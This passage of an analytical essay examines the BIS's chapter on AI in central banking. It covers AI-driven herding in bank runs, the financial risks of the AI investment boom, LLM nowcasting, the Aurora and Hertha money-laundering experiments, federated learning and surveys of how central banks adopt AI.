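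Danielsson and Uthemann also describe how firms come to trust AI because it does routine work well, and gradually give it harder decisions. Firms then end up depending on it in an unprecedented crisis, when the stakes are highest and it is least reliable because it has no useful data.

### Small shocks, large shocks

Danielsson and Uthemann's paper develops their work from 2023 and 2024 on how AI affects financial stability. They were not replying to the BIS, but they challenge the idea that human judgment can make AI safe, because they think people may be too slow to respond once a crisis starts.

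When a shock hits, a bank can stay in the market or run, which means selling risky assets and hoarding cash. The first to run gets the best prices, and the last may go bankrupt. A simple formula, which is not from their paper, shows why similar AI systems matter here. Let $p$ be the probability that the shock becomes a crisis, $c$ the cost of running from a false alarm, and $L$ the extra loss from staying in a real crisis. On average, running pays if

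$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

If $c$ is 1 and $L$ is 19, banks run when they think the probability is above 5%. If their estimates range from 2% to 8%, some sell while others buy, and the price falls only moderately. If they all use similar models and reach the same estimate, none run at 4% and all run at 6%.

AI would therefore calm small shocks and amplify large ones. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Each bank's estimate also depends on what it expects the others to do, so a run can start because banks fear one.

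This argument comes from economic theory, without data showing that AI has already had this effect. It is also hard to test before a crisis, because AI would make markets calmer in normal times whether or not it was making a crash more likely. Supervisors who watch only day-to-day volatility might conclude that AI had made the system safer. The argument depends on how many decisions firms hand over to AI. Danielsson and Uthemann expect competition to push firms to hand over many, because a firm that waits for human approval will trade after its rivals.

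### Lending without a human decision

In a crisis, central banks usually decide case by case what emergency help to offer. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that central banks should consider committing to lend automatically when market indicators cross set thresholds. This lending might also have to cover large non-bank firms in important markets. If AI systems expected this help, they would have less reason to run. In the formula, a credible promise lowers both the probability of a crisis and the loss from staying.

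The obvious drawback is moral hazard, because a bank that can count on help has less reason to hold cash or avoid risk. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting collateral rules in advance, with "haircuts" that would let a bank pledging $100 of bonds borrow only, say, $80. Haircuts protect the central bank from losses but don't stop banks from holding less cash, although a high interest rate on the loans would help.

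Traders could also exploit the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that private AI will find ways around regulations. If the threshold were published, traders could buy assets just before the help arrived, or try to push the indicator past it. A secret threshold would be harder to exploit but would reassure nobody. A threshold based on past crises may also fail if the next crisis is different, and a data error may set off lending when nothing is wrong.

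An automatic rule also cannot easily distinguish a bank that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. Central banks already lend overnight to banks on request against collateral, so limited automatic lending would be a smaller change than it sounds. The first loan could be automatic, small, short-term and expensive, which would give people time to decide on anything larger.

Danielsson and Uthemann also propose that supervisors use their own AI systems to test how banks' AI systems would react to hypothetical shocks. This could show in advance whether they would all sell at once. Such testing is cheaper and less risky than automatic lending, so it makes sense to try it first. However, an AI system may behave differently in a test than in a real panic.

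### The boom as a risk

The way companies pay for AI may also threaten financial stability. In 2024 the BIS described a "gold rush" and cited soaring investment in AI companies as a sign of rapid adoption. The chapter's table of risks to financial stability listed "spillovers from real sector" without explaining them, and its discussion of finance did not cover what would happen if the investment boom collapsed.

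By June 2026 this was one of the BIS's main concerns. It expected the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest networks of data centres, to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026. Their spending is outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, so some are borrowing.

According to the BIS, the companies may be spending so much partly because they expect only a few winners. Suppose three companies each spend $50 billion for what each believes is an even chance of winning a market worth $120 billion. Each expects to gain $10 billion, but together they lose $30 billion, even if the technology works as well as they hoped.

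The canal, railway, electricity and internet booms were also based on real breakthroughs, and each ended in a fall in investment and a recession. The AI boom could therefore end in a bust even if the technology succeeds. But the BIS's comparison includes only booms that ended badly, so it provides little evidence about how likely a bust is.

"Circular financing" makes the demand for AI harder to judge. For example, a chip maker buys a $10 billion stake in an AI lab, and the lab agrees to buy $10 billion of its chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The lab may well earn the money back from its own customers later, but until then the sales are weak evidence of what those customers want. The BIS warned that companies often disclose little about such deals, and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders.

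If investors lost confidence, the companies that build and equip data centres could lose revenue and struggle to repay their debts. Losses could then spread through direct lending funds, which lend to companies without going through banks. These funds have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. If they cut back, small and medium-sized firms that have nothing to do with AI could find it harder to borrow. A fall in share prices could also spread losses, because US stocks make up about 64% of a leading global index and American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the 1990s.

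The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis. The BIS named 2008 as a precedent for a joint fall in share and corporate bond prices, but it also named March 2020, when investors rushed for cash at the start of the pandemic. Markets recovered much faster in 2020, after central banks stepped in.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, also warned about high share prices, growing debt and circular financing. It suggested that a fall in AI-related assets might not do severe direct damage to euro area banks but could reach them through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. It judged that the banks had enough capital and cash to absorb shocks. The spending and much of the borrowing are on record, but the private contracts are not, so neither institution can estimate with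 much confidence how far losses from a bust would spread.

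## What central banks were asked to do and what followed

The BIS thought central banks could use AI to compile statistics, analyse the economy, oversee payments and supervise banks. Its two most detailed examples were nowcasting and the detection of money laundering.

### Estimating the economy from text

Official growth figures arrive weeks after a quarter ends. Until then, central banks rely on nowcasting models such as the New York Fed's, which reduces a wide range of data series to a few common factors and predicts GDP from them. According to the BIS, these models are limited because a lot of data arrives late and specialists have to build a separate model for each question.

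An LLM can help with late data by turning text into numbers. It reads news articles, company reports or social media posts, sorts the passages by subject, and marks each one as positive, negative or neutral. If a month's $T$ passages include $P$ positive and $N$ negative ones, a simple sentiment index and the resulting estimate of growth are

$$S = \frac{P-N}{T}, \qquad \hat{g} = a + bS$$

The central bank estimates $a$ and $b$ from past data on sentiment and growth. If $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 2, then 90 positive and 50 negative passages out of 200 give an index of 0.2 and a growth estimate of 1.9%. If the next month has 60 positive and 80 negative passages out of 200, the estimate drops to 1.3%, long before any official figure appears. Real models add many other indicators. Economists have used the same approach to measure supply chain bottlenecks from the Beige Book, the Fed's regular summary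 of business conditions around the United States.

Newspapers copy each other, so a hundred gloomy articles may contain only one piece of news. LLMs are also hard to test fairly. An LLM trained on text written in 2024 will look good at "predicting" the 2020 recession because its training data already describe it. A fair test can use only the months after the training data end, and there are few of those.

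An LLM can also predict the next figure in a statistical series without a separate model for each question. In 2024 the BIS wrote that general models of this kind had outperformed the best specialised ones. In 2025 it claimed only "similar accuracy" in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, a report to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Such models would still save economists work, but would not give them better forecasts.

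### Money launderers in simulated payments

Banks mostly look for money laundering with fixed rules, such as an alert for any large cash deposit. Criminals get around these rules by splitting money into small payments ("smurfing") and passing it through accounts at several banks, so that no single bank sees the whole chain. The rules also create a lot of useless work, since it is not uncommon for 95% or more of alerts to be false, according to the BIS.

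In *Project Aurora* (2023), the BIS Innovation Hub, which tries out new technology with central banks, compared a rule-based system for detecting money laundering with four machine-learning methods. The team generated artificial payments between people, businesses and banks in several countries, and planted laundering schemes among them. It ran each method on data from one bank, data pooled within a country, and data pooled across borders. The most successful method was a graph neural network, which learns from the links between accounts as well as from the accounts themselves.

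| Data available | Launderers found by graph neural network | Launderers found by best model with privacy technology |
|---|---|---|
| One bank | 58% | not applicable |
| One country | 66% | about 60% |
| Several countries | 79% | about 75% |

The figures in the middle column come from the BIS speech in which Shin presented the chapter. The same chart gives 17%, 18% and 24% for the rules. The BIS Innovation Hub says that rules found up to 25% of launderers with one bank's data, so the 24% is probably the single-bank result, and pooling did not help the rules. Shin's chart labels the 79% as the result of "privacy-preserving cooperation", but the Hub's report gives about 80% for the test without privacy technology and about 75% for the best result with it.

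Shin used Aurora to argue for sharing data across borders. But if the rules found 24% at a single bank, switching to a graph neural network added 34 percentage points without any sharing, and pooling across borders added another 21. Aurora's results therefore support adopting better software at least as strongly as they support sharing data. Pooling can also reveal a whole criminal network where a single bank would find a few of its members, a benefit these percentages don't measure.

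The best arrangement detected three times as many launderers as rules applied at individual banks, with 80% fewer false alarms. For example, if those rules now produce 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real cases, the best arrangement would find 150 real cases and raise 190 false alarms.

The results would probably be worse on real payments. Aurora's schemes lasted at most 14 days, every data field was complete, and all banks used the same format. The criminals never changed their methods, whereas real launderers adapt when banks start catching them. The team also knew which accounts were used for laundering. A bank knows only about the criminals somebody has caught, so its model may learn to find similar criminals and miss others. Aurora is useful for ranking methods under favourable conditions, but it can't predict what share of real launderers a bank would catch.

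A later experiment with the Bank of England, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, found smaller gains. It simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions in one country, using a model trained on anonymised bank data. The project tested how much the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all banks, could help banks find illicit accounts. The operator alone found 39% of these accounts, while banks working separately found 44%. With the operator's findings, the banks found 12% more, or about 49% of the total. The improvement was 26% for types of scheme that were not in the models' training data.

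Hertha doesn't contradict Aurora, because it used a different benchmark and gave the operator very little data. Its results suggest that a view across banks adds less when the banks already have good models of their own. Like Aurora, Hertha relied on simulated crime. The BIS also cites some evidence from real payments. In work on Canada's high-value payment system, machine learning got better at finding unusual transactions, though these aren't necessarily criminal.

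### Training a model without moving the data

The BIS said that central banks could work on AI models together without sharing data. Aurora tested one way to do this, called federated learning. A central server sends every bank the same model. Each bank trains it on its own records and sends back only the changed settings. The server averages them, giving more weight to banks with more records, and sends out the improved model for another round. For a single setting $w$, a common way to take the average is

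$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where bank $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and arrives at the value $w_k$. If a bank with 300 records arrives at 0.8 and a bank with 100 arrives at 0.4, the new setting is 0.7.

The records never leave the banks, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of them from the settings. Secure aggregation reduces this risk. In the example, each bank would multiply its setting by its number of records and send the result, 240 for one and 40 for the other. If they first agree on a secret number, say 1,000, the first bank can add it and the second can subtract it. The server receives 1,240 and −960. It can learn little from either number alone, but they still add up to 280, which it divides by 400 records to get 0.7.

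A drawback of federated learning in money laundering cases is that nobody sees the links between banks. In Aurora, the fully decentralised version found slightly less than 70% of launderers and cut false alarms by only 40%.

The Aurora team had first hoped to pool all the data using homomorphic encryption, which lets computers analyse data without decrypting it. The encrypted files were too large, so the team encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the rest. The BIS Innovation Hub warned that the law might still treat such data as personal, because anyone with the key could trace them back to a customer. The BIS later told the G20 that Aurora had succeeded "without violating privacy", but the customers in the data were fictitious, so no real customer's privacy was at risk.

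### Other projects and a survey of cyber experts

In June 2024, the BIS listed eight Innovation Hub projects that used AI, including Aurora. Ellipse matched news stories to the firms that supervisors watch, Gaia extracted climate data from company reports, and Spectrum organised millions of individual prices to help nowcast inflation. The Hub had finished Ellipse and the first phase of Gaia. It also reported practical problems, including slow responses, invented answers and LLMs that gave different answers to the same question.

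By October 2025 the BIS counted nine projects, after adding an assistant for supervisors who inspect banks. All six under way in 2024 were still running. The list is therefore weak evidence of AI in daily use, though this isn't a failure, since the Hub exists to experiment.

For cyber security, the BIS relied on a January 2024 survey of 32 central bank experts. Most thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks, especially by automating routine tasks. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure whether AI had stopped any attacks. The experts answered more than two years before Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws, so they might answer differently now.

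### An action plan without owners

The BIS's recommendations, headed "Toward an action plan for central banks", start from two choices, one about AI models and one about data. A central bank can buy a model, which is cheaper at first but leaves it dependent on a few suppliers and less able to see how the model works, or it can build its own, which requires expensive computers and staff. It faces a similar choice over data, because private companies own much of the useful material and have been raising prices and tightening conditions of use.

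Hiring staff may be the hardest part. In a May 2024 survey of 52 central banks, nearly nine in ten said recruitment had become harder over the past five years. Public institutions often cannot match private salaries for AI specialists, and some must also hire through civil service exams or require citizenship.

The BIS proposed that central banks share the costs. They could buy data jointly, train staff together, publish the code of their tools, and share models they had already fine-tuned (trained further on specialist material). Where the law protects the underlying records, they could exchange anonymised data or synthetic data (artificial records with similar statistical patterns).

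Sharing data also requires common labels. To use the number 2.1 correctly, a program needs metadata, or data about data, that identify it as, say, the annual percentage change in Chile's consumer prices in March. Central banks already have a common format for such labels, the Statistical Data and Metadata Exchange (SDMX) standard. If they all use it, a program can combine their figures without someone checking each definition by hand.

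The most concrete parts of the plan already existed. They included SDMX; BIS Open Tech, a platform for sharing statistical and financial software; and the BIS's international banking statistics, which date from the 1970s. The newer proposals, such as joint purchasing, shared models and the community of practice, had no named leader, budget or deadline. The BIS mostly wrote that central banks "could" do these things, and Shin said the BIS stood "ready to play its part".

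Small central banks would gain the most from shared AI tools, while large ones have most of the data, staff and bargaining power. A large central bank that can afford its own tools has little reason to spend money making them usable by others. The BIS is the obvious candidate to pay for that work. If many central banks rely on the same model, though, they may all misread the economy in the same way. The BIS described a similar risk for private firms.

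### Who built on the chapter

The chapter's influence is easiest to trace among institutions close to the BIS. One is the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum for central bank statisticians and economists, which has 110 members (Irving Fisher Committee, 2026). *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a report for the committee, cited the chapter and discussed the same choice between buying and building. The BIS reused much of the chapter, including the Aurora results, in its G20 report and again recommended collaboration. The SEACEN Centre, a research and training body for Asian central banks, cited the G20 report in *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026).

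These works spread the BIS's argument without testing it independently. Danielsson and Uthemann made the most substantial challenge to the BIS's view of financial stability, but they were not replying to the chapter.

### How much central banks use AI

The most detailed figures come from the survey that Araujo and colleagues reported in April 2025. Central banks in 60 jurisdictions, almost half of them European, answered it between September and November 2024. Of these, 88% used generative AI in some form, mainly to write text and code, but only 25% had several AI applications in full production. About a third had a policy on using AI, and three quarters restricted which tools staff could use.

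Central banks expected AI to have some of its largest effects in cyber security, but reported few applications there. They had made more progress in research and statistics, where an error is less likely to do immediate harm. Most used both open and proprietary models rather than choosing between buying and building.

NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* describes a smaller survey with similar results. The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank, surveyed ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion. More than 60% said AI did not yet support their core operations. If all ten answered, that means at least seven banks, so one or two different answers would have changed the headline result. The banks furthest along with AI were the most cautious about its risks.

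A University of Cambridge survey covered regulators and the financial industry between October 2025 and January 2026. Global News reports that 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the industry relied on OpenAI, which implies a lower share among the other respondents. A World Bank official said at the launch of the survey's report that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to adopt AI. According to Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, the report urged regulators to adopt AI agents themselves to keep up with the systems they oversee, which goes well beyond what most central banks were doing in late 2024.

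Central banks' use of AI seems to be growing. For its *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), the trade publication Central Banking asked economics departments how much AI was affecting their work. The average answer was three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 the Irving Fisher Committee's *Data science in central banking* (2026) still described central banks as "exploring and using" generative AI. The committee's October report, *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), also describes significant interest. Systems that central banks depend on every day are harder to find.

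### What the chapter changed

Much of this would probably have happened without the chapter. Central Banking's *Fintech Benchmarks 2024 report* (2024) found that 56.8% of central banks used AI or machine learning, up from 51.4% a year earlier, so use was rising before the BIS's advice could have had much effect. The Fed and Brazil's central bank had built AI tools for supervisors by 2021. The Irving Fisher Committee's survey started less than three months after the chapter came out, too soon for a central bank to have changed its budget and put a new system into production. Since then, models have become far more capable, which gives central banks a strong reason to adopt them whatever the BIS recommends.

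Sharing is a better test of the chapter's influence, because central banks are less likely to do it unprompted. In the survey by Araujo and colleagues, central banks rated sharing knowledge, code and examples as a priority, but 56% shared no AI code or models. Another 20% shared them "privately", which could mean only within their own institution, and 15% published them. These answers also came too early to show whether the chapter had an effect, but later surveys can be compared with them.

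The BIS has done some of the work itself. It retrained open language models on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers, and reports that their accuracy with monetary terms rose from roughly 50–60% to about 90%. The original models were small and old by current standards, so retraining a newer LLM might bring a smaller gain. The BIS is also refining Gaia so that it can eventually give the tool to other central banks. This is close to what the chapter proposed, although Gaia processes climate reports, which have little to do with interest rate decisions.
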